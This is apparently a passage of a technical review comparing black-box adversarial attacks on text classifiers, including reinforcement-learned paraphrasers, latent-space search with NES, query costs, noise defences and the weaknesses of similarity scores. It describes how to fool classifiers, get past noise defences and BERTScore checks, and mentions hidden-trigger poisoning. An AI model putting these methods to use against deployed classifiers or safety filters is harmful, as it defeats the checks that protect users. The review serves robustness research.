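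AdvExpander's insertions exposed errors that word substitutions missed. In recognising duplicate questions, BERT's accuracy was 36.6% under BERT-Attack. Adding TextFooler, so that either attack could succeed, lowered it to 32.8%. Adding AdvExpander instead lowered it to 22.7%, although AdvExpander alone was the weakest of the three attacks. Training another classifier on TextFooler's examples barely protected it from AdvExpander, raising its accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 24.1%.

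A new modifier nearly always changes a sentence's meaning, so AdvExpander is designed to preserve only the label. If two questions are duplicates, it adds the same modifier to both. People gave the correct label to 80.0% of its altered question pairs, compared with 85.0% of the originals and 71.5% of TextFooler's versions.

### Rewarding a paraphraser for fooling the classifier

Reinforcement learning can train one generator to attack many inputs without the target's gradients. The generator produces a sentence, the attacker computes a reward from the target's reply, and an update makes sentences with high rewards more probable. The update uses the same log-derivative trick as NES, but adjusts all the generator's weights instead of the mean of a noise distribution.

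In Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, the generator first learned from five million pairs of paraphrases and misspelled sentences. The reward for a new sentence x' was then

$$r = (1 - p_{\text{true}}) + 0.5\,s_{\text{meaning}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{spelling}}$$

where the last two terms measure similarity of meaning and closeness in spelling. Each update compared a randomly sampled sentence with the one the generator considered most probable, and favoured the sample if its reward was higher. Before this stage, the generator's sentences lowered a classifier's accuracy on IMDB by 38% of its original value. Afterwards, they lowered it by 79%, from 89.95% to 18.5%.

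In a human evaluation of 100 successful examples, 94.6% of the labels matched the original class. The average similarity to the original was 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, which Vijayaraghavan and Roy take as evidence that the meaning survived. That seems generous, since 3 meant "very similar".

Because the terms are added, a successful attack can make up for lost meaning. If both similarity scores run from 0 to 1, an unrelated sentence that completely fools the classifier gets a total of 1.0, while the unchanged original, with a true-class probability of 0.95, gets only 0.80.

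Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, close this loophole by giving no reward to a sentence that fails any of their tests. They start from T5, a language model already trained to paraphrase. Its output must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, must not appear to contradict it, and must be acceptable English of about the same length. If it passes, the reward is

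$$r = \min(10,\ 35 \times \text{drop in } p_{\text{true}})$$

with a minimum of zero. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 earns 7 points, and any fall of more than 0.29 earns the full 10. A paraphrase can therefore earn the maximum while the classifier still gets the label right.

A second safeguard penalises drift from the original paraphraser. If π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and T is the number of tokens, the update uses

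$$r - b(x) - 0.4 \cdot \frac{\log \pi(x'|x) - \log \rho(x'|x)}{T}$$

The baseline b(x) is the average reward for recent paraphrases of the same input, so a paraphrase gains probability only if it does better than usual. The last term is a sampled estimate of the KL divergence between the two models, and it grows when the new model assigns more probability to wording that the old one would rarely produce. This penalty is small compared with the reward. If the new model makes each token ten times as probable as before, the penalty is 0.4 × 2.3, or about 0.9 points, while a successful sentence can receive a reward of 10.

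The tuned model writes 48 paraphrases of each input, and the attack succeeds if any of them passes the tests and changes the classifier's label. The success rate rose from 14.5% with the original paraphraser to 85.5% on Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its text gives 61.9% and 82.0% for the tuned model. The improvement is large either way. However, in a blind check by three of the researchers, only about 59% of the tuned model's adversarial examples on financial news kept the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-level attack and 100% for the original paraphraser.

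### Collapse onto a few tricks

During training, Roth and colleagues saw their model add phone numbers, switch into French, repeat phrases and write double negatives such as "fails to fail". It also learned to soften a review by adding "nonetheless" or "however" at the start or end, and it shortened some sentences to two words. The researchers banned the added contrast words and the very short outputs, but allowed the other changes as long as the result passed the remaining tests.

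The finished model also reused the same phrases across many inputs, a natural result of sharing weights between them. A phrase that lowers the classifier's confidence on many texts is rewarded each time, so training makes it more probable across inputs. The model then samples alternatives less often, so those that would also work have fewer chances to be rewarded. GBDA can't collapse this way because it starts over with each text.

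The repetition makes some of the counts less impressive. On financial news, an average of 27.6 of the 48 paraphrases succeeded, but many were nearly identical. For a sentence saying that net sales "decreased to EUR 49.8 million", the six published successes all use "were limited to" and differ mainly in the article, the capital letter and where the sentence breaks off. All six expose the same weakness in the classifier, which no longer labelled the news negative when the sentence used that phrase.

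In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward to train a model that substitutes tokens instead of paraphrasing. They freeze almost all of BERT and train about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. This limits how far the model can change, but they don't penalize drift. Their reward can include USE similarity, but they set its weight to zero in the entailment experiments.

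RL-ATTACK reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on SNLI to 2.0% with an average of 13 queries. The same attack with an untrained BERT reduced accuracy to 5.7% with 18 queries, so training accounts for only a small part of the success. In one published example, the attack changed "those people." to "those peopleg". A reader would see this as a typo, so the classifier's new answer is wrong, but the example tests how the classifier handles typos rather than paraphrases.

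### The access and queries that training needs

| Method | What the attacker fits | Access for training or fitting | Replies needed from the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | A matrix for one input | A surrogate's gradients | Labels |
| DILMA | A language model for one input | A surrogate's gradients | None |
| Ren and colleagues | A generator for all inputs | The target's gradients | None |
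| AdvExpander | A modifier generator for all inputs and a small network for each | The target's probabilities for the small network | None beyond those used in fitting |
| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | A generator for all inputs | The target's probabilities | None |
| Roth and colleagues | A generator for all inputs | The target's probabilities | Labels for up to 48 paraphrases |
| RL-ATTACK | A token substituter for all inputs | The target's probabilities | Probabilities |

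Papers on trained generators usually count only the queries made after training. Chen and colleagues argue that training queries matter little when the attacker trains on a cheap model offline. This argument is reasonable when the attacker owns that model, but in their entailment experiments they trained on the target model itself.

Training a generator can take many queries. For Rotten Tomatoes, Roth and colleagues used 2,972 training texts. In each pass, they generated one paraphrase of every text for the update and 48 more for the baseline, which could take up to about 146,000 queries. The strongest word-level attack they tested averaged 976 queries per text, 928 more than the trained model. The trained model would have to attack about 157 texts to offset the training queries from one pass, and about 15,700 to offset those from the maximum of 100 passes. The word-level attack also had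 a higher success rate, at 93.9%. Training a generator therefore makes sense for attacking a very large number of texts, or when the attacker can train on a surrogate and the results transfer.

### Diffusion models

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* catalogues eighteen diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers but only four on text models of any kind, including chatbots. Four attacks are too few to compare diffusion with the other methods.

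The survey's categories include the same choice between training once and fitting each input. An attacker can train the diffusion model to produce adversarial examples, or leave it unchanged and alter the latent representation of one input. A third option is guidance, which uses a classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step. A black-box attacker would have to get that gradient from a surrogate model, as GBDA does. Diffusion could improve on GBDA because the model can use the words on both sides when it fills a position, which should make mismatches such as "a asset" less common. A diffusion attack would still need a separate check on meaning.

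## Does the search space or the search method bring success?

Moraffah and Liu made the only direct comparison of the three search spaces. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers trained on short news items (AG News) and on longer reviews of films (IMDB) and businesses (Yelp). They compared S2B2-Attack, which samples from a learned distribution, with the GAN attack and four paraphrase attacks. They describe two of these, SCPN and SynPG, as blind. The other two are versions of MAYA that rewrite at sentence level, one using only the classifier's labels and the other using its probabilities.

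### Six attacks on three classifiers

Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the average USE similarity to the original in brackets.

| Dataset | Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | S2B2-Attack | 81.2% (0.72) | 83.6% (0.72) | 80.9% (0.70) |
| AG News | MAYA, probabilities | 75.2% (0.56) | 77.1% (0.54) | 75.3% (0.54) |
| AG News | MAYA, labels | 71.3% (0.54) | 73.6% (0.56) | 69.9% (0.51) |
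| AG News | GAN | 70.2% (0.62) | 72.2% (0.62) | 68.6% (0.60) |
| AG News | SCPN | 63.4% (0.58) | 67.4% (0.59) | 63.1% (0.59) |
| AG News | SynPG | 66.8% (0.51) | 67.1% (0.54) | 66.1% (0.50) |
| IMDB | S2B2-Attack | 62.2% (0.65) | 65.0% (0.65) | 63.5% (0.67) |
| IMDB | MAYA, probabilities | 54.7% (0.46) | 57.6% (0.48) | 52.6% (0.43) |
| IMDB | MAYA, labels | 49.8% (0.46) | 50.9% (0.46) | 46.2% (0.46) |
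| IMDB | GAN | 44.6% (0.51) | 48.4% (0.52) | 45.1% (0.50) |
| IMDB | SCPN | 38.2% (0.44) | 42.2% (0.43) | 39.2% (0.45) |
| IMDB | SynPG | 35.1% (0.39) | 35.7% (0.39) | 36.1% (0.38) |
| Yelp | S2B2-Attack | 66.9% (0.71) | 66.9% (0.74) | 64.1% (0.70) |
| Yelp | MAYA, probabilities | 52.8% (0.48) | 54.1% (0.46) | 52.9% (0.47) |
| Yelp | MAYA, labels | 48.9% (0.48) | 49.1% (0.48) | 46.9% (0.48) |
| Yelp | GAN | 38.6% (0.48) | 36.5% (0.45) | 40.5% (0.49) |
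| Yelp | SCPN | 48.2% (0.45) | 48.9% (0.47) | 45.3% (0.45) |
| Yelp | SynPG | 45.1% (0.39) | 43.9% (0.41) | 45.0% (0.40) |

S2B2-Attack has the highest success rate and similarity in all nine comparisons. Moraffah and Liu report an advantage of about 15% over the best label-only attack, close to its average lead of 14 percentage points over label-only MAYA. Its average lead over the version of MAYA that uses probabilities is only 9 points. An attacker can therefore get about a third of the improvement over label-only MAYA by using probabilities while still searching over paraphrases.

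Moraffah and Liu attribute the attacks' ranking to the feedback they use, with blind attacks doing worst, those that use labels better, and those that use probabilities best. The Yelp results contradict this, because the GAN attack uses labels but trails both blind attacks on every classifier, by 4.5 to 12.4 points. Evidently, a poor search space can outweigh the benefit of label feedback.

The GAN's training data may partly explain the Yelp result. Moraffah and Liu ran the GAN attack and SCPN with the code and trained weights from *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), whose GANs learned from short sentences. Length alone can't explain the result, since IMDB reviews are also long and the GAN attack beats both blind attacks there. But one of the library's two GANs learned from film reviews. If Moraffah and Liu used that one, it would suit IMDB better than Yelp's reviews of restaurants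 and shops.

They also measured grammar and fluency for the attacks on BERT. The error figures are the increase in grammatical errors over the original text, as counted by the program LanguageTool.

| Attack | IMDB, errors | IMDB, perplexity | Yelp, errors | Yelp, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | 1.45 | 98.6 | 1.67 | 109.8 |
| MAYA, probabilities | 1.90 | 116.4 | 2.17 | 162.1 |
| MAYA, labels | 1.83 | 121.9 | 2.29 | 171.3 |
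| GAN | 2.98 | 136.9 | 3.22 | 175.2 |
| SCPN | 3.93 | 164.9 | 3.86 | 186.3 |
| SynPG | 4.61 | 238.2 | 4.91 | 264.8 |

The perplexity comparison favours S2B2-Attack because GPT-2 computes the perplexity and the attack's decoder is a GPT-2 with further training. The decoder therefore tends to write text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. S2B2-Attack also ranks first on the grammar counts, which don't have this bias.

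S2B2-Attack also has a setting that the other attacks lack, the weight λ on its similarity penalty. Moraffah and Liu tested values from 0 to 2 against RoBERTa and judged that 0.5 and 1 best balanced similarity and success. The choice of λ can't by itself explain the attack's lead, because λ trades similarity against success and S2B2-Attack leads on both.

### Three spaces crossed with four search methods

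The six attacks differ in both search space and search method, so comparing them can't show which of the two brings success. Moraffah and Liu therefore ran a second experiment on BERT that combined each space with several search methods. Blind search uses no feedback. Label search generates candidates until one changes the label. Lowest-probability search, which they call heuristic, selects the candidate with the lowest true-class probability. NES uses the probabilities to shift the distribution that produces the candidates.

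| Search method | AG News, distribution | AG News, GAN | AG News, paraphrase | IMDB, distribution | IMDB, GAN | IMDB, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 81.2% (0.72) | – | – | 62.2% (0.65) | – | – |
| Lowest probability | 77.3% (0.68) | 73.1% (0.61) | 75.2% (0.56) | 52.3% (0.56) | 57.4% (0.50) | 54.7% (0.46) |
| Labels | 75.4% (0.67) | 70.2% (0.62) | 68.1% (0.59) | 45.9% (0.55) | 44.6% (0.51) | 42.9% (0.50) |
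| Blind | 69.1% (0.66) | 62.9% (0.60) | 63.4% (0.58) | 40.1% (0.50) | 38.9% (0.45) | 38.2% (0.44) |

The GAN's rate on IMDB is misprinted as "0.57.4" in Moraffah and Liu's paper. It is given here as 57.4%, which is the rate whether they meant 57.4 or 0.574.

Going from blind paraphrases to the full attack raises the success rate by 17.8 points on AG News and 24.0 on IMDB. Switching first to the learned distribution, with the search still blind, adds 5.7 points on AG News and 1.9 on IMDB. Replacing blind search with NES then adds the remaining 12.1 and 22.1 points. By this count, the search method accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on AG News and nine-tenths on IMDB.

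The order of the changes affects how much each one adds, but the search method still contributes more than the search space. If the attacker first switches from blind to lowest-probability search among paraphrases, that adds 11.8 points on AG News and 16.5 on IMDB. Moving to the learned distribution then adds 2.1 points on AG News but loses 2.4 on IMDB. Finally, switching to NES adds 3.9 points on AG News and 9.9 on IMDB.

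Those last gains are the best evidence for Moraffah and Liu's main argument, that a continuous space lets probabilities guide the writing of new candidates. NES needs such a space, so the gains come from the space and the search method together. The gains are substantial on IMDB and modest on AG News, where picking the lowest-probability candidate accounts for 8.2 of the 12.1 points that NES adds to blind search.

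The search space affects similarity more consistently than it affects success rate. Under every search method that all three spaces share, the learned distribution has the highest similarity, followed by the GAN and then paraphrases. Success rates have no fixed order; with lowest-probability search on IMDB, for example, the GAN has the highest rate at 57.4%, followed by paraphrases at 54.7% and the distribution at 52.3%.

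Moraffah and Liu attribute the paraphrases' low similarity to fixed templates, and the GAN's second place to its instability.

The success rates probably understate the value of the learned distribution, because attacks succeed more easily when the text can differ more from the original. On IMDB, lowest-probability search succeeds slightly more often with paraphrases than with the distribution, but the paraphrases are less similar to the original (0.46 versus 0.56). Moraffah and Liu set no minimum similarity in this experiment. A fairer test would count only successes with a similarity of at least, for example, 0.6.

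### Faults in the crossed experiment

Moraffah and Liu mark NES as not applicable to the GAN, although it could search the GAN's latent vectors too. Without that result, we can't tell whether NES works better with a VAE than with a GAN. If NES improved on lowest-probability search by the same 9.9 points on IMDB, the GAN's success rate would reach about 67%, ahead of the 62.2% for S2B2-Attack. The experiment therefore supports using NES but gives little reason to prefer one latent space to another on success rate.

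Text attacks can also search a continuous space with a gradient-free method other than NES. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) introduced Gray MANGO and described it as the first text attack to use continuous optimisation without gradients. Its overall reduction in accuracy was competitive with that of other black-box attacks, but its sentences were less similar to the originals. In one test, it lowered a BERT model's accuracy from 94.7% to 35.1% with about 3,160 queries and a similarity of 0.77, while BERT-Attack lowered it to 3.9% with about 150 queries and a similarity of 0.93. Continuous search therefore doesn't guarantee a better attack.

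The search space varies within the paraphrase column. Moraffah and Liu say that all its results use MAYA's paraphrasing method, but the blind results are identical to SCPN's in the first experiment, even to the last decimal of the similarity. The lowest-probability results are identical to those of MAYA with probabilities, and the label results match neither version of MAYA. The apparent gains of 11.8 and 16.5 points from lowest-probability search therefore include the effect of replacing SCPN's paraphrases with MAYA's.

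SCPN may not have been blind, since OpenAttack's version checks labels as it goes through its ten templates. Unless Moraffah and Liu changed the code, the "blind" paraphrases had about ten attempts with label feedback. If the blind search of the learned distribution had only one attempt, the new space's advantage is larger than its measured leads of 5.7 and 1.9 points.

The number of attempts is also a problem for the other rows. IMDB has two classes, so a sentence changes the label exactly when its true-class probability falls below one half. If any sentence in a list does this, the sentence with the lowest true-class probability does too. Label search and lowest-probability search must therefore succeed on the same inputs if they choose from the same list. Yet in the learned distribution, lowest-probability search succeeds on 52.3% of IMDB reviews and label search on 45.9%.

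The two searches must have examined different candidates. Lowest-probability search may have built new sentences from the best ones so far, as MAYA does, which would be a real benefit of using probabilities. Or it may have tried more sentences. Moraffah and Liu give a query limit only for NES, so we can't tell from the table whether lowest-probability search used feedback better or just made more attempts.

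Extra attempts alone can raise the success rate substantially. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a surrogate classifier to prepare altered texts, then sent either one or five of them to the target. Against a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews, the success rate was 50.6% with one attempt and 82.7% with five. Against GPT-4.1, it rose from 50.8% to 80.7%. Both increases are larger than the gain from blind search to NES in Moraffah and Liu's experiment. A better control for NES would be 1,000 random samples from the starting distribution, with no learning.

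The NES results have a separate problem. Moraffah and Liu say that they used no similarity constraint in the crossed experiment, but the NES figures are identical to those of the complete attack, which normally includes a similarity penalty. If the penalty was active, it helped NES preserve similarity while the other searches had no such help, and the rise in similarity from 0.68 to 0.72 on AG News may have nothing to do with the search method. The penalty also tends to lower the success rate, so NES might have succeeded more often without it. If the penalty was inactive, the results in the first experiment must have come from an attack without one of its main components.

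The three generators also differ in quality. Moraffah and Liu trained OPTIMUS on text from each dataset they attacked, but not the GAN or SCPN, an LSTM from 2018. The type of network alone made a large difference to Goyal and Durrett's paraphrases. The consistent similarity ranking may therefore reflect the strength and training of the generators rather than the difference between paraphrases and latent vectors. Testing this would require training a modern paraphraser on the same reviews and news stories.

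Chance could also explain the smallest differences. Moraffah and Liu don't report how many texts they attacked, but if each attack was tested on 1,000 texts, two equally good attacks could easily differ by about four points. The search space's 1.9-point effect on IMDB is well within that range, but the 22.1-point gain from NES is far outside it.

### A conflicting result for the GAN

Zeng and colleagues tested their library's attacks on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. They included SEA, which is based on the replacement rules of Ribeiro and colleagues.

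| Attack | Success rate | USE similarity | Perplexity | Grammatical errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 12% | 0.90 | 398 | 2.2 | 2 |
| SCPN | 68% | 0.56 | 432 | 2.7 | 11 |
| GAN | 41% | 0.26 | 512 | 4.2 | 2 |
| TextFooler | 90% | 0.87 | 621 | 4.6 | 131 |

Here the GAN is well behind SCPN on both success and similarity. In Moraffah and Liu's crossed experiment, it always had a higher similarity than paraphrases, although they took the GAN attack from the same library. The conflict is hard to explain. The library's GAN was trained on film-review sentences, so the attack should stay closer to the original on these sentences than on news stories, but its similarity was 0.26 on the sentences and 0.62 on the news. The two teams may have used different GANs or settings. The GAN's second place in the similarity ranking is much less certain than the learned distribution's first place.

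The GAN's count of two queries is also suspicious. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 points per round, so two is far too low unless the library counts a whole batch of sentences as one query.

SEA and SCPN both use paraphrases, but their success rates differ by 56 points and their similarities by 0.34, a larger gap than any between the three spaces in Moraffah and Liu's experiment. Paraphrase search spaces can therefore differ from one another at least as much as they differ from a latent space.

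### Search methods compared in the same space

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods within a fixed search space, a controlled experiment that sentence-level attacks still lack. They repeated the comparison in three spaces of word substitutions. The first consists of a word's nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors, adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. The second takes substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning, and the third takes them from the dictionary WordNet.

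Most of the search methods differ in how many partly altered texts they keep. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best change and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts. The methods that need the fewest queries go through the words in a fixed order and take the best substitute for each. A genetic algorithm combines parts of the better texts in a population of 60, while particle swarm optimisation moves each text towards the best ones found so far.

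These are the results for BERT on short film reviews, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Search method | GloVe neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Words ranked by the effect of deleting them | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy search | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search, eight texts | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
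| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

The search space has the larger effect here. With beam search, moving from GloVe neighbours to HowNet adds 59 points. Switching from the worst search method in the table to the best adds 5 points with GloVe neighbours, 12 with WordNet and 34 with HowNet.

The three most thorough search methods all stop at 21.8% with GloVe neighbours. They have probably found nearly every review that can be attacked successfully with those substitutes, so a better search would add little. The search method matters more when the space contains many adversarial texts that are hard to find.

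The two experiments vary different things, which may explain why the search method mattered more than the search space in Moraffah and Liu's results but not in these. Yoo and colleagues' weakest method still uses the classifier's probabilities to choose each substitute, whereas Moraffah and Liu's weakest search uses no feedback. Yoo and colleagues' GloVe space is also stricter than their HowNet space. Both require a similarity of at least 0.9 between the whole texts, but GloVe also requires it between the swapped words. Some of HowNet's high success rate may therefore come from worse substitutes. Moraffah and Liu set no minimum similarity in any of their three spaces, so differences in strictness were less likely to lower one space's success rate.

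More elaborate searches also used more queries for little extra success. Across the experiments, particle swarm optimisation used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, leaving out one extreme case, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in just one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts and a fixed word order for long ones, where trying every word at every step takes many queries.

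Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, also changed only the search. The usual method finds the word that most affects the prediction by deleting each word in turn. Their best version first finds the most influential sentence and then looks for words within it. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, this reduced the average number of queries by 15%, from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. The saving of about 26% that they report is relative to a binary search that used 484 queries.

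Most of their other results follow the same pattern, with fewer queries and similar success rates. The exception is GPT-2 on IMDB, where a version that splits the text into three parts raised the success rate from 90% to 98% and reduced the queries from 593 to 475.

### What different attacks cost in queries

| Attack | Target | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one attempt | DistilBERT, film reviews in five classes | 50.6% | 1 |
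| Wang and colleagues, five attempts | DistilBERT, film reviews in five classes | 82.7% | 5 |
| SCPN | BERT, film-review sentences | 68% | 11 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, film-review sentences | 87% | 52 |
| TextFooler | BERT, film-review sentences | 90% | 131 |
| MAYA | BERT, AG News | 94.8% | 173 |
| Belde and colleagues, by sentence | DistilBERT, IMDB | 98% | 362 |
| S2B2-Attack | BERT, AG News | 81.2% | 1,000 |

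S2B2-Attack uses the most queries of any attack in the table. Moraffah and Liu call 1,000 queries a maximum, but their algorithm has no rule for stopping early, so as written it uses all 1,000 on every text. An attacker could use fewer by stopping once a sample fools the classifier and is similar enough to the original, but would lose the later rounds, in which the penalty can make the sentences more faithful.

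The attacks that use the fewest queries have requirements or weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Wang and colleagues count only the final attempts, not the 50 texts they first send to the target to get labels for training the surrogate. Those 50 add little per text if the attacker has thousands of texts, but a lot if there are only a handful. Their classes also run from very negative to very positive, so changing "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success. Still, they show that a label-only attack on a current type of classifier needn't use many queries. With five attempts per text, their attack succeeded on 56.1% to 80.7% of texts against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while the best of the other label-only attacks they tested reached 55.6% to 66.8% with 12 to 17 queries.

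SCPN needs few queries because it generates only a few paraphrases, and their quality can be very low on long or unusual texts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that, across five misinformation tasks, SCPN used about 12 queries per text and fooled the classifiers on 38% to 94% of texts. Its scores for preserved meaning were only 0.08 to 0.39 out of 1, with the lowest score on the task where it reached 94%. On that task, BERT-Attack fooled the classifiers slightly more often and scored 0.64 to 0.66 for meaning, but it used about 490 to 650 queries per text. SCPN's low query count is therefore of little value when its paraphrases no longer resemble the originals.

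### Defences that disturb the probabilities

A defender can make the search harder without changing the set of sentences an attacker can write. The defence in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* adds new, small random noise to the classifier's internal vectors on each query, so the same sentence gets slightly different probabilities each time. The defender sets the noise so that accuracy on ordinary text falls by no more than about one percentage point.

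Most score-based attacks compare two texts by the difference in their scores for the true class. Suppose the noise has variance ν in every dimension, and let a and b be the gradients of the score with respect to the internal vectors of the two texts. If the noise is small, the difference keeps its correct average but now varies randomly, with variance

$$\nu\,(\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2)$$

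(The paper omits the squares from the formula, apparently by mistake.) The attack goes wrong when this variation is large compared with the real difference between the candidates.

Suppose one paraphrase gives the true class a probability of 0.64 and another gives it 0.70, and noise changes each reported probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker should continue from the first paraphrase, but the second will appear better about one time in five. Sending each paraphrase ten times and averaging the replies reduces the error rate to less than one in 200 but takes ten times as many queries.

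MAYA makes this kind of comparison in every round. In one published example, it chose the first paraphrase in a list when the classifier had no defence and the last one with the noise. On a sample of AG News stories, the noise reduced MAYA's success rate from 94.8% to 77.5% and raised its average number of queries from 173 to 199.

The noise interferes with MAYA's choices but doesn't change its paraphrases, and MAYA still succeeds on more than three-quarters of the stories. Much of its success must therefore come from having so many candidates. However, the search contributes more than the 17 points lost to noise, because noisy probabilities still contain useful information.

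Textual Manifold Defense did better against MAYA by acting on the candidates themselves. It moves the internal vectors of an unusual text closer to those of ordinary text, and it reduced MAYA's success rate to 70.2%. It needs an additional network and makes the classifier a third slower, whereas the noise adds less than 3% to the running time. Training the classifier on small changes to word vectors hardly helped, as MAYA still succeeded 92.2% of the time.

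Noise can also mislead attackers who see only labels. Some label-only attacks start from a heavily altered text that already fools the classifier, then restore the original words until the label is about to change back. The final text is close to the boundary between two classes, so it may have fooled the classifier only because of noise in one query. To check for this, the researchers sent each final text to the classifier five more times and took the most common label. The success rate of one attack fell from 38.1% to 15.4% with moderate noise and to 5.7% with the strongest noise they tried.

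Averaging over repeated queries works against the defence, but it requires many more queries. When TextFooler repeated queries under its original query limit, it ran out, and the classifier's accuracy under attack on AG News rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times the limit, accuracy fell to 41.0%.

S2B2-Attack may be less sensitive to this kind of noise than MAYA. Each NES update averages over 20 samples instead of relying on a single comparison, so random errors in their losses tend to cancel out. The noise would still make each estimate of the direction less precise. Nobody appears to have tested S2B2-Attack against this kind of noise. An attacker would need to send each final sentence several times, since a sentence that fools a noisy classifier once may not fool it again.

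## Do the adversarial sentences keep their meaning?

In Moraffah and Liu's comparison, S2B2-Attack scores highest on both attack success and USE similarity. Whether readers would agree that its sentences keep more of the meaning depends on how closely USE similarity tracks meaning. The score's accuracy matters most for sentences that an attack selects because they fool a classifier.

### What similarity scores miss

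A sentence encoder such as USE tends to give similar vectors to sentences that share a topic and most of their words. The resulting similarity score works well for ordinary text but can be too high or too low for an altered sentence. The first pair below comes from *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, and the others are invented.

| Original | Rewrite | Original words that remain | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
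| Grease did not have a soundtrack | Grease did include a soundtrack | 4 of 6 | No, the negation is gone |
| The film came out in 1990 | The film came out in 1991 | 5 of 6 | No, the year is different |
| The critic defended the director | The director defended the critic | 5 of 5 | No, the roles have swapped |
| The cast is a delight | I loved watching these actors | 0 of 5 | Yes, or nearly |

An encoder that averages word vectors gives both sentences in the third pair the same vector, so their cosine similarity is 1. Encoders that use word order can give them different vectors, but the difference may still be small.

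BERTScore has difficulty with antonyms because language models learn about words from their contexts, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts. Sultana and colleagues warn that an attacker could get past a BERTScore check by replacing an adjective with its antonym. BERTScore also averages over tokens, so one changed word barely lowers the score. If only the year changes in a ten-token sentence, and the new year matches the old one at 0.85 while the other nine tokens match perfectly, the average is 0.985. With the same change in a fifty-token text, it would be 0.997.

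A BERTScore above 0.98 is weak evidence that an adversarial sentence kept its meaning, because sentences with opposite meanings can score almost as high. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) relies partly on such scores, for edits by TextFooler and BERT-Attack, when it describes most of its adversarial changes to scientific papers as "subtle and semantically faithful".

Similarity scores can also be too low. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) studies attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a classifier's training data. It compares human annotations of the altered film reviews with scores from USE and ParaScore, a measure designed for paraphrases. Neither measure correlated strongly with the annotations. The highest automatic scores usually went to an attack that adds a sentence and leaves the rest unchanged, while paraphrasing attacks scored low.

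USE's correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark is consistent with these findings. The benchmark's sentence pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, and a measure can do well by telling those extremes apart. Nearly all of an attack's candidates resemble the original, so the measure has to detect much finer differences.

### Tuning an attack on a similarity score

An attack that tries to keep a similarity score high favours sentences that the score overrates, as also happens with language-model judges. Suppose two candidates fool the classifier. One is a faithful paraphrase with a BERTScore of 0.90, and the other drops the word "not" and scores 0.97. The attack picks the second. An attack that includes the score in its loss also steers its search towards such sentences.

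Evaluating adversarial sentences with a second measure helps only if it catches distortions that the first one misses. If both miss changed negations and numbers, for example, the evaluation won't reveal them. S2B2-Attack has BERTScore in its loss, and Moraffah and Liu evaluate it with USE. BERTScore and USE both compare vectors that a network learned from text, so they probably miss some of the same distortions, which would make the evaluation less independent than it appears.

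### Thresholds set to human judgement

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose a similarity threshold. They first distinguished four kinds of constraint that an attack might have to meet, and illustrated violations of them by altering the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics requires the meaning to stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
- Grammaticality rules out "Shall I compares thee".
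- Overlap limits how many characters may change, which rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's".
- Non-suspicion requires the text to look unaltered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", since Shakespeare never wrote "gonna".

Morris and colleagues then took 100 successful attacks per dataset from both TextFooler and an earlier genetic algorithm. Ten crowd workers rated each example on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70.

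These ratings are much less favourable than the 0.91 out of 1 that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. Jin and colleagues asked about similarity, and Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and added a grammar checker. They used further surveys to choose both thresholds, and compared whole texts with a BERT-based encoder instead of USE. The last column of the table shows the results without the word threshold but with the other two checks.

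| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Success, original TextFooler | Success, all strict checks | Success, no word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
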